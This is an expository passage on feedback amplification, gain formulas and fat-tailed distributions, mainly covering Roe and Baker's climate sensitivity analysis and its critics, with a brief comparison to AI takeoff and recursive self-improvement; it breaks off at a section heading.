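# Feedback Amplification and Fat Tails in Climate Sensitivity and AI Takeoff

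## Feedback, gain and heavy tails

Feedback occurs when part of a system's output returns to it as further input. Warming of the Earth sets off changes that bring more warming, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly help with the research that produces better AI systems. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, showed that modest uncertainty about the strength of climate feedbacks produces a long upper tail of possible warming. In simple models of AI research, progress fades on one side of a threshold and speeds up by itself on the other. Does the mathematics that makes extreme warming hard to rule out do the same for an extreme AI takeoff, meaning a very fast passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it?

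### Feedback and gain

Consider a microphone and a loudspeaker in the same room. A singer's voice enters the microphone, an amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it into the room. Some of that sound reaches the microphone and goes round again. Let the voice's first pass through the loudspeaker have strength 1, and suppose that each pass returns with a fixed share, f, of the strength of the pass before it. The second pass then has strength f, the third f × f, and the total is

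1 + f + f² + f³ + …

(This assumes that the returning sound waves line up with the original ones. In a real room they do so only at certain pitches, which is why a badly placed microphone howls on one note.)

If the total is finite, call it G. Everything after the first term is f times the whole series, so G = 1 + fG, and therefore G = 1/(1 − f). The share f is the feedback factor. G is the gain, the response with feedback divided by the response without it. Roe's 2009 review of the method for earth scientists, *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, takes both terms from electronics, where the engineer Harold Black worked out the idea in 1927 while trying to cancel distortion in telephone relays. Some climate papers swap the two names, so a "gain" of 0.65 in that literature may well be a feedback factor. Roe and Baker trace the swap to a 1984 paper by James Hansen and colleagues.

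The table applies the formula to four values of f. Its third column shows what happens if f is 0.04 higher than expected.

| Feedback factor f | Gain 1/(1 − f) | Gain if f is 0.04 higher | Passes needed to reach 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100 | 90 |

Overestimating f by 0.04 hardly changes the answer at f = 0.5 but multiplies it by five at f = 0.95. The last column grows too, because strong feedback needs many trips round the loop to reach its full effect. Roe stresses the same close connection between feedback strength and response time in physical systems.

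At f = 1 each pass is as strong as the one before, so the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. The algebra also fails there, since no finite number satisfies G = 1 + G. Above one, the formula gives a meaningless result. At f = 1.25 it gives −4, while the actual sum, 1 + 1.25 + 1.56 + …, grows faster with every term. One is therefore the critical value of f. A real loudspeaker does not become infinitely loud, because the amplifier reaches its maximum output. The returning share then falls, and the howl settles at a loudness that the simple sum cannot predict. Roe notes more generally that once f reaches one, some process missing from the model must eventually bring the system to a new balance.

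Positive feedback (f above zero) leads to a runaway only if f reaches the critical value of 1, though it is a common mistake to think that any positive feedback does. In 2006 the climate science blog RealClimate used the same geometric sum to correct this mistake, and placed the Earth's climate below the critical value, unlike that of Venus. Negative feedback damps the response, so at f = −1 the gain is one half.

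When several feedbacks act at once, their feedback factors add up but their gains do not. In Roe's example, one feedback would by itself raise the response by 50% and another would by itself double it. Their feedback factors are 1/3 and 1/2, which sum to 5/6, so the combined gain is 6. This is more than the 2.5 that adding the two separate increases would give, because each feedback also amplifies the extra response that the other has caused. A system can therefore come close to the critical value through several feedbacks, even if none of them looks alarming alone.

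### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, calls this "equilibrium climate sensitivity". It uses "transient climate response" for the warming at the moment of doubling when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and "Earth system sensitivity" for a response that includes the slow adjustment of the ice sheets.

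A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts to the energy balance of each square metre of the planet. The Earth then warms until it radiates enough extra heat to space to restore the balance. If nothing else changed, Roe puts the warming that this takes at 1.2 to 1.3 °C. This is the equivalent of the singer's voice on its first pass. (The IPCC lists the extra radiation itself, under the name "Planck response", among the feedbacks. Roe and Baker make it part of the system without feedback, so their f and the panel's "net feedback" are different quantities.)

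Other things also change as the climate warms. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. High layers of the atmosphere warm more than the surface and lose heat to space more readily, which partly offsets the water vapour effect. Climate scientists usually count these two related effects together. Melting ice and snow uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, and warming alters both effects.

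Roe and Baker give average feedback factors from two sets of climate models. In the set that Brian Soden and Isaac Held analysed in 2006, the factors are 0.31 for water vapour and its offset, 0.22 for clouds, and 0.09 for ice and snow, for a total of 0.62. In Robert Colman's 2003 set, they are 0.42, 0.17 and 0.11, for a total of 0.70. With 1.2 °C as the starting point, the formula gives about 3.2 °C for the first total and 4.0 °C for the second. Clouds contribute the most uncertainty, although water vapour and its offset are the largest item in both sets.

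### AI takeoff and the intelligence explosion

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The idea that this could happen quickly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", meaning a rapid rise in the ability of AI systems driven by their own work on their successors.

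In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) returns to Good's argument and observes that it depends on repetition, with the first system building a second, the second building a third, and so on. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Ord applies the term broadly, whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and even when the gains soon run out.

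That last possibility casts doubt on Good's "unquestionably", because each machine in a chain can be better than the one before even as the improvements shrink. If each improvement were half the size of the previous one, the total improvement from an endless chain would be only twice the first, just as endless passes at f = 0.5 only double the sound. Whether the loop explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which recent economic models express through a returns parameter with a critical value of one.

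Takeoff also differs from climate sensitivity in what counts as extreme. An extreme climate outcome is a large eventual rise in temperature, while an extreme takeoff is a great deal of progress in a short time. In some of the models Ord examines, AI ability rises to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. Researchers typically expect such a model to stop matching reality before that date, perhaps because AI ability has some upper limit, as the amplifier does.

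### Thin tails, skewed distributions and fat tails

A probability distribution shows how likely an uncertain quantity is to fall in each range of values, and its tail is the part far from the typical values. Human height, an example in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, has almost no tail. Most adults are about 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times the height of the shortest. City sizes vary far more. New York had 8 million people at the 2000 census, at least 150,000 times the population of the country's smallest town.

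Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The sizes of the largest cities roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size y is inversely proportional to y raised to a fixed power, called the tail index. At an index of 1, outcomes ten times as large are ten times as rare; at an index of 2, they are a hundred times as rare. A fat tail is one that follows a power law.

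The table compares four distributions. In each, half of all outcomes lie above the typical value, and the percentages follow from the formulas.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 2 times the typical value | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation half the typical value) | 2.3% | about 1 in 10⁷² | below 1 in 10⁸⁵⁰⁰ |
| Log-normal (standard deviation 1 in the natural logarithm) | 24% | 1.1% | about 1 in 490,000 |
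| Power law, tail index 2 | 12.5% | 0.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Power law, tail index 1 | 25% | 5% | 1 in 200 |

A value ten times the typical one is practically impossible under a normal distribution, but occurs on average once in twenty draws under a power law with index 1.

The table includes a log-normal row because people often confuse "skewed" with "fat-tailed". A quantity is log-normal when its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its distribution is strongly skewed, with many modest values and a few very large ones. The chance of exceeding twice the typical value is almost the same as under the power law with index 1. At a hundred times the typical value, the chance is more than two thousand times higher under the power law. Newman gives the example of North American birds, whose numbers vary between species by a factor of more than 100,000 but probably follow a log-normal distribution, not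 a power law. "Long-tailed" is a safer word for a distribution that is merely stretched or skewed. Statisticians commonly use "heavy-tailed" for any tail that falls more slowly than an exponential, which includes both the log-normal and the power law.

Observations near the middle of a distribution are little help in identifying which kind of tail it has, and observations far out are scarce. Newman warns that a power law is only one of several candidates for describing highly skewed data.

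A tail index of 1 or less also makes the mean infinite. Splitting the possible values into bands, from 10 to 100 times the typical value, from 100 to 1,000 times, and so on, shows why. Each band contributes to the mean in proportion to the size of its values times their probability. At an index of 2, values in the next band are ten times as large and a hundredth as likely, so each band contributes a tenth of what the previous one did. The contributions form a geometric sum with a ratio of 0.1, which is finite. At an index of 1, values in the next band are ten times as large and a tenth as likely, so every band contributes the same amount. The ratio is then one, and the sum grows without limit, as the loudspeaker's did.

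Any actual set of measurements has a finite average, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean. Newman explains that in such cases averages vary enormously between samples, because each depends on whether the sample happens to include a giant value, so the average of one sample is a poor guide to the next. He estimates tail indices of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars, measured by battle deaths relative to population, and for the strength of solar flares. (Newman's own exponents are higher by one because they describe the probability density, not the chance of exceeding a value.) For the populations of American cities the index is about 1.3, so the mean is finite.

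Most real quantities have some upper limit, and any limit makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the limit. For the power law with index 1, excluding everything above 1,000 times the typical value gives a mean of 3.8 times the typical value. Raising the limit to a million times gives a mean of 7.3 times. At a tail index of 0.5, the same change raises the mean from about 16 times the typical value to about 500 times.

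## How uncertain feedbacks stretch the upper range of climate sensitivity

By 2007 climate scientists had spent some thirty years trying to narrow the range of climate sensitivity, but it had hardly changed despite better computers and observations. Most studies found that values between 2 and 4.5 °C were most likely, with small probabilities of much higher ones. Explanations had focused on poor knowledge of single processes (clouds above all), complicated interactions between processes, and the chaotic behaviour of the climate. Roe and Baker argued that none of these is needed to explain the tail of high values, because any system whose feedbacks are linear, substantially positive and somewhat uncertain will have one. RealClimate's *The certainty of uncertainty* (2007) pointed out on the day their paper was published that papers from 1984 and 1988 contain essentially the same result.

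### From extra energy to warming

Roe and Baker derive the gain formula from the planet's energy balance. The extra energy from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ΔR, would by itself warm the planet by ΔT0 = λ0ΔR, where λ0 is the warming per watt, about 0.3 °C in climate models. They assume that the feedbacks supply further energy in proportion to the warming, an amount C × ΔT, so that

ΔT = λ0(ΔR + CΔT)

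Collecting the ΔT terms on one side, and writing f for λ0C, gives

ΔT = ΔT0/(1 − f)

With ΔT0 = 1.2 °C, a sensitivity of 2 °C corresponds to f = 0.40 and a sensitivity of 4.5 °C corresponds to f = 0.73.

Suppose now that the estimate of f is slightly wrong. The gain changes by the size of the error times the slope of the curve 1/(1 − f), and that slope is 1/(1 − f)², or G². If σ is the spread of f (its standard deviation), then

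spread of ΔT ≈ ΔT0 × G² × σ

With an average f of zero, a σ of 0.13 makes the warming uncertain by only 0.16 °C. With an average f of 0.65, the gain is 2.9, and the same σ makes the warming uncertain by 1.3 °C. This is about eight times as much because the uncertainty scales with the square of the gain, which is 8.2.

This rule treats errors in both directions alike, which is accurate only when σ is small. The curve steepens towards f = 1, so raising f increases the warming more than lowering f by the same amount reduces it. An f of 0.65 gives 3.4 °C. Raising f by 0.13 gives 5.5 °C, an increase of 2.0 °C, while lowering it by 0.13 gives 2.5 °C, a decrease of 0.9 °C. Raising f by 0.26 gives 13.3 °C, while lowering it by 0.26 gives 2.0 °C.

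### Where the spread of f comes from

Roe and Baker measured the uncertainty in f by how much the models disagreed within each of their two sets. If the errors in separate feedbacks are independent, σ² for the total is the sum of the squared spreads. The table lists each feedback's spread and its share of σ², calculated from these spreads.

| Feedback | Spread, Soden and Held's models | Share of σ² | Spread, Colman's models | Share of σ² |
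|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water vapour and its offset | 0.04 | 10% | 0.06 | 19% |
| Clouds | 0.12 | 88% | 0.11 | 63% |
| Ice and snow | 0.02 | 2% | 0.06 | 19% |
| All feedbacks | 0.13 | 100% | 0.14 | 100% |

The two sets differ in quality as evidence. Soden and Held, in *An Assessment of Climate Feedbacks in Coupled Ocean–Atmosphere Models*, compared 14 models under one scenario of rising greenhouse gases. For each model they took the difference between the climates of 2000–2010 and 2100–2110, and they applied the same radiation calculation to all 14. Colman surveyed published results from modelling groups that had used different methods and, in many cases, quite old models, so part of the scatter in his set may come from the methods. The weak point in Soden and Held's set is the cloud feedback, which they could obtain only as the remainder after subtracting everything else.

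Even a small feedback can matter, because only its spread enters σ. Ice and snow have the smallest average feedback in Colman's set, yet contribute as much uncertainty as water vapour. The size of the cloud feedback also matters, because it raises the gain that magnifies every other error. The IPCC's *What Explains the Current Spread in Models’ Climate Sensitivity Estimates?* (2007) gives a sensitivity of about 1.9 ± 0.15 °C for current models without their cloud feedbacks, and 3.2 ± 0.7 °C with them. An uncertainty of 0.15 °C at a sensitivity of 1.9 °C implies that the other feedbacks contribute a spread in f of 0.05. By the G² rule, once clouds have raised the sensitivity to 3.2 °C, that same spread produces an uncertainty of 0.43 °C, almost three times as much.

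### The distribution of warming

A probability distribution for f implies one for ΔT. If f is as likely to lie between 0.60 and 0.61 as between 0.85 and 0.86, then warming is as likely to lie between 3.00 and 3.08 °C as between 8.0 and 8.6 °C. The same probability is spread over a much wider range at the higher temperatures, so the density (the probability per degree) is about seven times lower at 8 °C than at 3 °C.

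The general formula has the same two parts. If p is the density of f, the density of ΔT is p at the corresponding f, multiplied by the change in f per degree of warming. Since f = 1 − ΔT0/ΔT, that change is ΔT0/ΔT², and so

density of ΔT = (ΔT0/ΔT²) × p(1 − ΔT0/ΔT)

Roe and Baker assume that p is a normal distribution. Roe justifies this in his 2009 review with the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors is approximately normal whatever the separate errors look like. He adds that observational studies also find a roughly normal f. The theorem is less help if one error dominates the sum, as the cloud error does here, unless that error is itself the sum of many independent ones.

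Roe and Baker's supporting material shows that including the factor ΔT0/ΔT² is equivalent to starting from the belief that all values of f are equally likely and then updating on evidence with normal errors. Some studies instead start by treating all values of ΔT as equally likely, which removes the factor and makes the tail fatter. Without the factor, the density levels off above zero at high temperatures, so the probabilities add up to a finite total only if ΔT is given a maximum.

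### The worked example

Roe and Baker's main illustration uses a normal distribution for f with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the climate models. One can find the chance of exceeding a given temperature by converting it into a value of f and counting how many standard deviations that value lies above the mean.

Half of the probability lies above f = 0.65, so the median sensitivity is 1.2/0.35, or 3.4 °C, whatever the value of σ. Sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C when f is above 0.733, which is 0.64 standard deviations above the mean. Since f is normally distributed, the chance of this is 26%. Sensitivity exceeds 8 °C when f is above 0.85, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of this is 6%. The probability density of sensitivity peaks at 2.8 °C.

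The critical value f = 1 lies 2.69 standard deviations above the mean, so f has about a 0.4% chance of reaching or exceeding it. The formula gives negative warming when f exceeds 1, and Roe and Baker describe such values as an unphysical, catastrophic runaway. Their density for ΔT covers only positive temperatures, so it excludes this 0.4%. The exclusion lowers the chance of exceeding 8 °C from 6.2% to 5.8%.

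Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, rescaled the distribution to make up for the missing part. In their rescaled distribution, sensitivity has a 5% chance of falling below 2.1 °C and a 5% chance of exceeding 8.6 °C. The upper value is four times as far from the median as the lower one. The formula reproduces both values.

### A tail index of one

The rule for extreme warming is simpler than the full distribution. The sensitivity exceeds some high value y when f lies between 1 − ΔT0/y and 1. For y = 100 °C, that is the interval from 0.988 to 1. Over so narrow an interval the density of f hardly changes, so the probability is roughly its height times its width:

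chance of exceeding y ≈ p(1) × ΔT0/y

Doubling y halves the chance of exceeding it, so the tail index is 1 and the mean is infinite. The argument works for any density, normal or not, that is continuous and positive at f = 1, whatever its mean or spread.

In the worked example p(1) is 0.082, so the rule gives a chance of about 0.098/y that climate sensitivity exceeds y degrees. The table compares this with the exact chance, counting only cases with f below one.

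| Sensitivity above | Exact chance | Chance by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 16 °C | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 °C | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 200 °C | 0.052% | 0.049% |

The rule is accurate only at temperatures too high to take literally. Between 8 and 16 °C, the chance of exceeding a given temperature falls by a factor of about four, as it would under a power law with index 2. The mean is infinite only because of the far end of the tail. Beyond about 100 °C, each tenfold range of temperature adds only 0.23 °C to the mean, but there is no end to these ranges. The worked example has a fat tail in the strict sense, but the worry for climate policy comes from the long, skewed stretch between 4.5 and about 15 °C.

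The spread of f affects how much probability the tail contains, but not its index. At a mean of 0.65, p(1) is 0.009 for σ = 0.10 and 0.43 for σ = 0.20, so doubling the spread makes extreme warming about fifty times as likely. The index depends on the shape of p near f = 1. If p fell linearly to zero as f approached 1, the index would be 2 and the mean finite. If p reached zero at a lower value of f, say 0.9, sensitivity could not exceed 12 °C. Critics of Roe and Baker have concentrated on the assumed shape of p near f = 1.

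### Whether better knowledge narrows the range

Roe and Baker's most discussed claim is that foreseeable progress in understanding climate processes will not greatly narrow the range of climate sensitivity. They think this is also a likely reason the range had not narrowed before. The claim depends on how the probability just above the IPCC's range of 2 to 4.5 °C changes as σ falls. The table shows this for a mean f of 0.65. Its last column includes cases where f is one or more.

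| σ | Most likely value | Below 2 °C | 2 to 4.5 °C | 4.5 to 8 °C | Above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4 °C | 11% | 56% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.8 °C | 3% | 71% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 3.0 °C | 1% | 79% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 °C | 0% | 95% | 5% | below 0.01% |

The chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C hardly changes when σ is halved from 0.20 to 0.10. As knowledge improves, some probability moves out of this band towards the centre, but about as much moves into it from above. Roe (2010), in *Knowability and no ability in climate projections*, describes the same effect in terms of the most likely value, which rises as the spread narrows. He puts the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C at about 25% and expects it to remain "stubbornly persistent".

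The chance of exceeding 8 °C, by contrast, falls from 16% to 2%. Roe and Baker (2008) give a similar table in the slides for a talk, *The shape of things to come*, and conclude that σ makes little difference even there. Their table understates the effect for two reasons. It leaves out cases with f of one or more, which are 4% of the total at σ = 0.20. It also gives an 8% chance of exceeding 8 °C in the row labelled 0.1, where the formula gives 2%. That row is probably mislabelled, since 8% matches a σ of 0.15.

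To check whether the persistence in the middle band is an artefact of the normal curve's tail, Roe and Baker removed every value of f that would give more than 8 °C. The chance of exceeding 5 °C then stays between about 12% and 16% for any σ from 0.10 to 0.30, so that part of their claim does not depend on the extreme tail.

This claim depends on σ staying in that range. Halving σ from 0.13 to 0.065 would cut the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C from 26% to 10%, and at 0.05 it would be about 5%. The claim is therefore partly a judgement about how much scientists can learn. Roe and Baker had reasons to be pessimistic, because σ includes real variation in the strength of the feedbacks, which research cannot remove, as well as incomplete understanding and imprecise measurement. They also suggest that interactions missing from the linear formula might add a spread of about 0.1. Combined with 0.13,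 this would give a σ of 0.16 and raise the chance of exceeding 8 °C from 6% to about 11%.

The benefit of reducing uncertainty also depends on the mean of f. If research halved the uncertainty about clouds and left everything else unchanged, the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C would fall from 19% to 6.5% in Soden and Held's set, which has a mean of 0.62, but only from 41% to 37% in Colman's set, which has a mean of 0.70. This is because 4.5 °C corresponds to f = 0.733, and when the mean is close to that value, narrowing the distribution leaves nearly as much probability above it as before. At σ = 0.20, the formula shows the chance of 4.5 to 8 °C doubling from 11% to 22% as the mean rises from 0.55 to 0.75, although Roe and Baker say that this chance is also insensitive to the mean.

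### Fits to published estimates

If the formula is the main reason for the long tail, it should match distributions that other researchers obtained by other methods. Roe and Baker first compared it with results from the climateprediction.net project, which ran one climate model thousands of times with different settings for its uncertain processes. With the unadjusted values of f and σ from the two model sets, the formula matched the project's distribution quite well. A mean f of 0.67 and a σ of 0.12 gave a closer match. They then fitted the formula to the results of six more studies, with mean f between 0.15 and 0.86 and σ between 0.10 and 0.35.

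The unadjusted comparison is stronger evidence than the fits. For each fit, Roe and Baker solved for the mean and standard deviation (σ) of f that reproduced the height and position of the distribution's peak, so agreement near the peak is guaranteed and only the rest of the curve tests the formula. They report some differences, mostly in the tail. One of the six distributions, which Jonathan Gregory and colleagues derived from climate observations in 2002, came from an equation of the same form, so its agreement adds little. The fit to it also has a mean of 0.86 and a σ of 0.35, which would place about a third of the normal curve at f of one or more.

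The observational equation also divides by an uncertain quantity. Sensitivity is the warming so far, divided by the net extra energy that caused it, and multiplied by the extra energy from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Roe and Armour put the warming at 0.76 ± 0.11 °C and the net energy, after subtracting what the oceans have absorbed, at 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. The central values give a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. If the net energy is 0.55 higher, sensitivity is 1.9 °C, and if it is 0.55 lower, 8.0 °C. Most of this uncertainty comes from aerosols, fine particles from pollution that cool the planet by an amount that is hard to measure. The observations cannot rule out that a small amount of extra energy caused the warming so far, in which case the climate is very sensitive.

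Roe and Baker also tested the assumption that f stays constant as the planet warms. A warmer planet sheds heat more efficiently, and its water vapour feedback weakens, but together these effects lower f by only 0.01 to 0.02. Removing the skew entirely would take changes about 25 times as large.

They ended by forecasting that the range in the next IPCC report would not differ greatly from the one in the 2007 report. The forecast could come true even if their explanation is wrong, because the range would also stay the same if σ did not shrink, and Roe's review gives some reason to expect it would not. The review compares feedback estimates that James Hansen and colleagues made in the mid-1980s with those of Colman and of Soden and Held, and finds them remarkably similar despite more than twenty years of intensive research in between.

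## Objections to the climate result

Roe and Baker's fat tail depends on assuming that f follows a normal distribution up to one, that feedbacks keep the same strength as the planet warms, and that every value of f is equally plausible before considering any evidence. Critics have disputed all three assumptions. Others accepted the model but rejected the conclusion that better knowledge of feedbacks would hardly narrow the range of climate sensitivity.

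### How to measure the width of the range

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, agree that a mean f near 0.65 magnifies uncertainty. They argue that reducing the uncertainty about f should therefore greatly reduce the uncertainty about warming. Roe and Baker found otherwise because they measured uncertainty about f by its standard deviation, σ, but judged uncertainty about warming mainly by the chance of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C.

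For any quantity, the probability of falling in a fixed interval is a poor measure of the distribution's width. Hannart and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution centred on 0 and the interval from 1 to 3. If the standard deviation is tiny, almost no values reach the interval, and if it is enormous, almost all of them fall below 1 or above 3. The probability therefore rises and then falls as the standard deviation grows. It is 23% at a standard deviation of 1.5, 24% at 2 and 21% at 3, so doubling the standard deviation from 1.5 to 3 barely changes it.

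Hannart and colleagues prefer a standard measure such as the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. The table compares the two measures for a mean f of 0.65.

| σ | Middle half of the distribution | Width | Chance of 4.5 to 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 to 5.6 °C | 3.1 °C | 18% |
| 0.13 | 2.7 to 4.6 °C | 1.8 °C | 20% |
| 0.10 | 2.9 to 4.2 °C | 1.4 °C | 18% |
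| 0.05 | 3.1 to 3.8 °C | 0.7 °C | 5% |

Halving σ at least halves the width of the sensitivity distribution. Roe and Baker were right that the probability of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C changes little as long as σ stays between about 0.10 and 0.20. But they were wrong to conclude that the whole distribution resists narrowing. They did not mention this criticism when they answered other critics in 2011.

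The current value of σ also matters. Hannart and colleagues put it at about 0.09, and halving that would cut the chance of a sensitivity of 4.5 to 8 °C from 16% to 3%. Roe and Baker's 0.13 comes from adding the errors in separate feedbacks as if they were independent. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found that they are not independent in climate models, because models with strong cloud feedback tend to have weaker feedbacks from ice and water vapour. His 95% range for sensitivity is 2.1 to 5.5 °C with this offsetting and 1.9 to 8.0 °C without it. Converted into f, those ranges imply σ values of about 0.09 and 0.12, so the offsetting explains most of the gap between Hannart's figure and Roe and Baker's. If the offsetting comes from the way modellers adjust their models, and the real climate lacks it, the smaller figure understates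 the uncertainty.

### The shape of f near one

In a 2007 post titled *Roe and Baker* on the blog julesandjames, the climate scientist James Annan wrote that it is hard to find any theoretical or practical basis for a normal distribution of f that stops abruptly at one. Removing the cutoff doesn't help, since values of f above one would give negative sensitivities.

Hannart and colleagues note that a normal distribution cut at one also leaves sensitivity without a finite mean. They suggest giving 1 − f a skewed distribution over positive values, such as a log-normal or a gamma, which keeps f below one without any cut. The table compares four distributions for f, each with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13 before any cut.

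| Distribution of f | Above 4.5 °C | Above 8 °C | Above 16 °C | Far tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, cut at 1 | 26% | 5.8% | 1.4% | Power law, index 1 |
| Normal, cut at 0.9 | 24% | 3.6% | 0 | Ends at 12 °C |
| Gamma for 1 − f | 28% | 3.1% | 0.08% | Power law, index about 7 |
| Log-normal for 1 − f | 28% | 1.5% | 0.002% | Thinner than any power law |

The shape of the probability distribution for the feedback factor f hardly affects the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. But it changes the chance of exceeding 8 °C by a factor of about four, and it almost entirely determines the chance of exceeding 16 °C or any higher threshold. No one can choose between these shapes from the spread of existing climate models, because the models provide little information about values of f above 0.9.

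Roe and Baker answered this objection with a test that excluded all values of f above 0.85, and they cited the test again in 2011. With those values excluded, the formula still reproduces published distributions well. This supports a skewed distribution with substantial probability between 4.5 and 8 °C, but not a fat tail, because the cutoff removes everything above 8 °C. A power law is not needed to describe plausible warming either, because it becomes accurate only at temperatures far beyond those a linear model of today's climate can represent.

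### Feedbacks that weaken as the planet warms

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, object that the linear formula fails exactly where Roe and Baker's tail comes from. Roe and Baker take the extra energy that a warmer planet loses to space to be proportional to the warming. Zaliapin and Ghil add the next term of the series:

ΔR = (1 − f)ΔT/λ0 + aΔT²

The number a measures how fast the planet's resistance to warming grows as it warms. When f is well below one and the warming is small, the new term makes little difference. As f approaches one, the linear term vanishes and only the new one remains, so that at f = 1

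ΔT = √(ΔR/a)

When f = 1 and ΔR is 4 watts per square metre, warming is 6.3 °C if a is 0.1 and 2 °C if a is 1. For any positive a, warming stays finite at f = 1 and above. The power-law tail also disappears, because warming can exceed a very high temperature only if f is far above 1, where a normal distribution has almost no probability.

Roe and Baker's small correction for nonlinear effects lowers the feedback factor f by about 0.003 per degree of warming, which is equivalent to an a of about 0.01. Zaliapin and Ghil reply that this calculation replaces ΔT² with a constant times ΔT, which makes the equation linear again, so the response still becomes infinite at a slightly different f. They add that the test uses a model that was already nearly linear.

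Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, accept the algebra but dispute the size of *a*. They collected twelve estimates from eight modelling studies, all between about −0.06 and +0.06. They say *a* would have to be almost ten times as large to reduce the skew significantly. Zaliapin and Ghil had considered values from 0.1 to 10. Four of the twelve estimates are negative, which means that feedbacks strengthen with warming and increase the skew.

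They also point out that any curve must reproduce the typical model result, which is about 3.5 °C of warming when a linear analysis gives f = 0.65. To meet this condition, the next table uses a shifted mean of f that keeps the median warming at 3.4 °C, with σ still at 0.13.

| a (watts per square metre per °C squared) | Above 4.5 °C | Above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|
| +0.06 | 21% | 1.5% |
| 0 | 26% | 6% |
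| −0.06 | 31% | 18% |

Roe and Baker are right that the distribution stays skewed for every value of a in their survey. But the chance of exceeding 8 °C varies by a factor of twelve across these values, which they treat as small. In the bottom row, nearly all of the 18% comes from cases in which the equation has no solution.

In their *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"* (2011), Zaliapin and Ghil concede that the 2007 paper openly assumed a linear relationship, which removes their main concern. They still doubt that a can stay constant over seven or eight degrees of warming. They also say that neither a narrow distribution of f nor one skewed towards low values would produce a long upper tail of warming. Their claim about skewed distributions is too strong, because the gamma and log-normal shapes above both skew f towards low values and still give a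 long upper tail.

Zaliapin and Ghil argue that extreme sensitivity occurs near a tipping point, where the current climate stops being stable and the planet shifts to a different one. In their simple energy-balance model, the planet freezes if sunlight falls by about 10%. Roe and Baker object that the model puts today's global temperature at 300 kelvin instead of the actual 288, and that the model's climate would be unstable at 288. Zaliapin and Ghil answer that they meant only to illustrate a qualitative effect.

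### Feedbacks that strengthen as the planet warms

A tipping point towards a hotter climate would matter more for global warming. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015), in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, use the same quadratic equation to look for one. (They define a with the opposite sign. The values here follow Zaliapin and Ghil, so a negative a means strengthening feedback.) When a is negative, warming strengthens the feedbacks, and stronger feedbacks cause more warming. If this goes far enough, the planet never regains its balance. The quadratic equation has no solution when f exceeds

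1 − 2λ0√(|a| × ΔR)

The critical value of f is therefore below one, and it falls as more carbon dioxide is added. With λ0 = 0.3 and a = −0.058, which Bloch-Johnson and colleagues derive from one climate model, the critical value is 0.72 for one doubling of carbon dioxide and 0.61 for two. A planet with their average model feedback, an f of about 0.65, would warm by an unremarkable 3.9 °C after the first doubling and then run away after the second. (The paper gives 3.4 °C, but its equation gives 3.9 °C.) Measurements made during the first doubling might not reveal the danger.

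Bloch-Johnson and colleagues explain that terms missing from the quadratic equation would eventually stop its runaway warming, after a jump that might be modest or might reach hundreds of degrees. They give two possible reasons why published models seldom show such jumps. Modellers may discard versions that fail to settle, as happened to 20% of the versions in one experiment with a Japanese model. Strong feedbacks may also weaken by themselves. For example, a feedback that depends on the loss of low clouds must end once the clouds have gone.

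The physical evidence on the sign of a is mixed. Roe and Baker assumed that the water vapour feedback weakens with warming, but Bloch-Johnson and colleagues say that it strengthens. They estimate an a of about −0.05 for water vapour, its offset and the planet's heat loss combined, about five times the size of Roe and Baker's estimate and opposite in sign. The feedback from snow and ice, however, weakens with warming, because once they have melted they can no longer amplify it. An early study that included this effect implies an a of about +0.1 for all feedbacks except clouds, whose contribution is uncertain.

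In more recent modelling, *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2021) found that in 13 of 14 climate models, each further doubling of carbon dioxide brings more warming than the last, mostly because feedbacks change with temperature. Nonlinearity can remove the fat tail, as Zaliapin and Ghil showed, but in most current models it seems to raise the risk of high warming.

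### Starting beliefs

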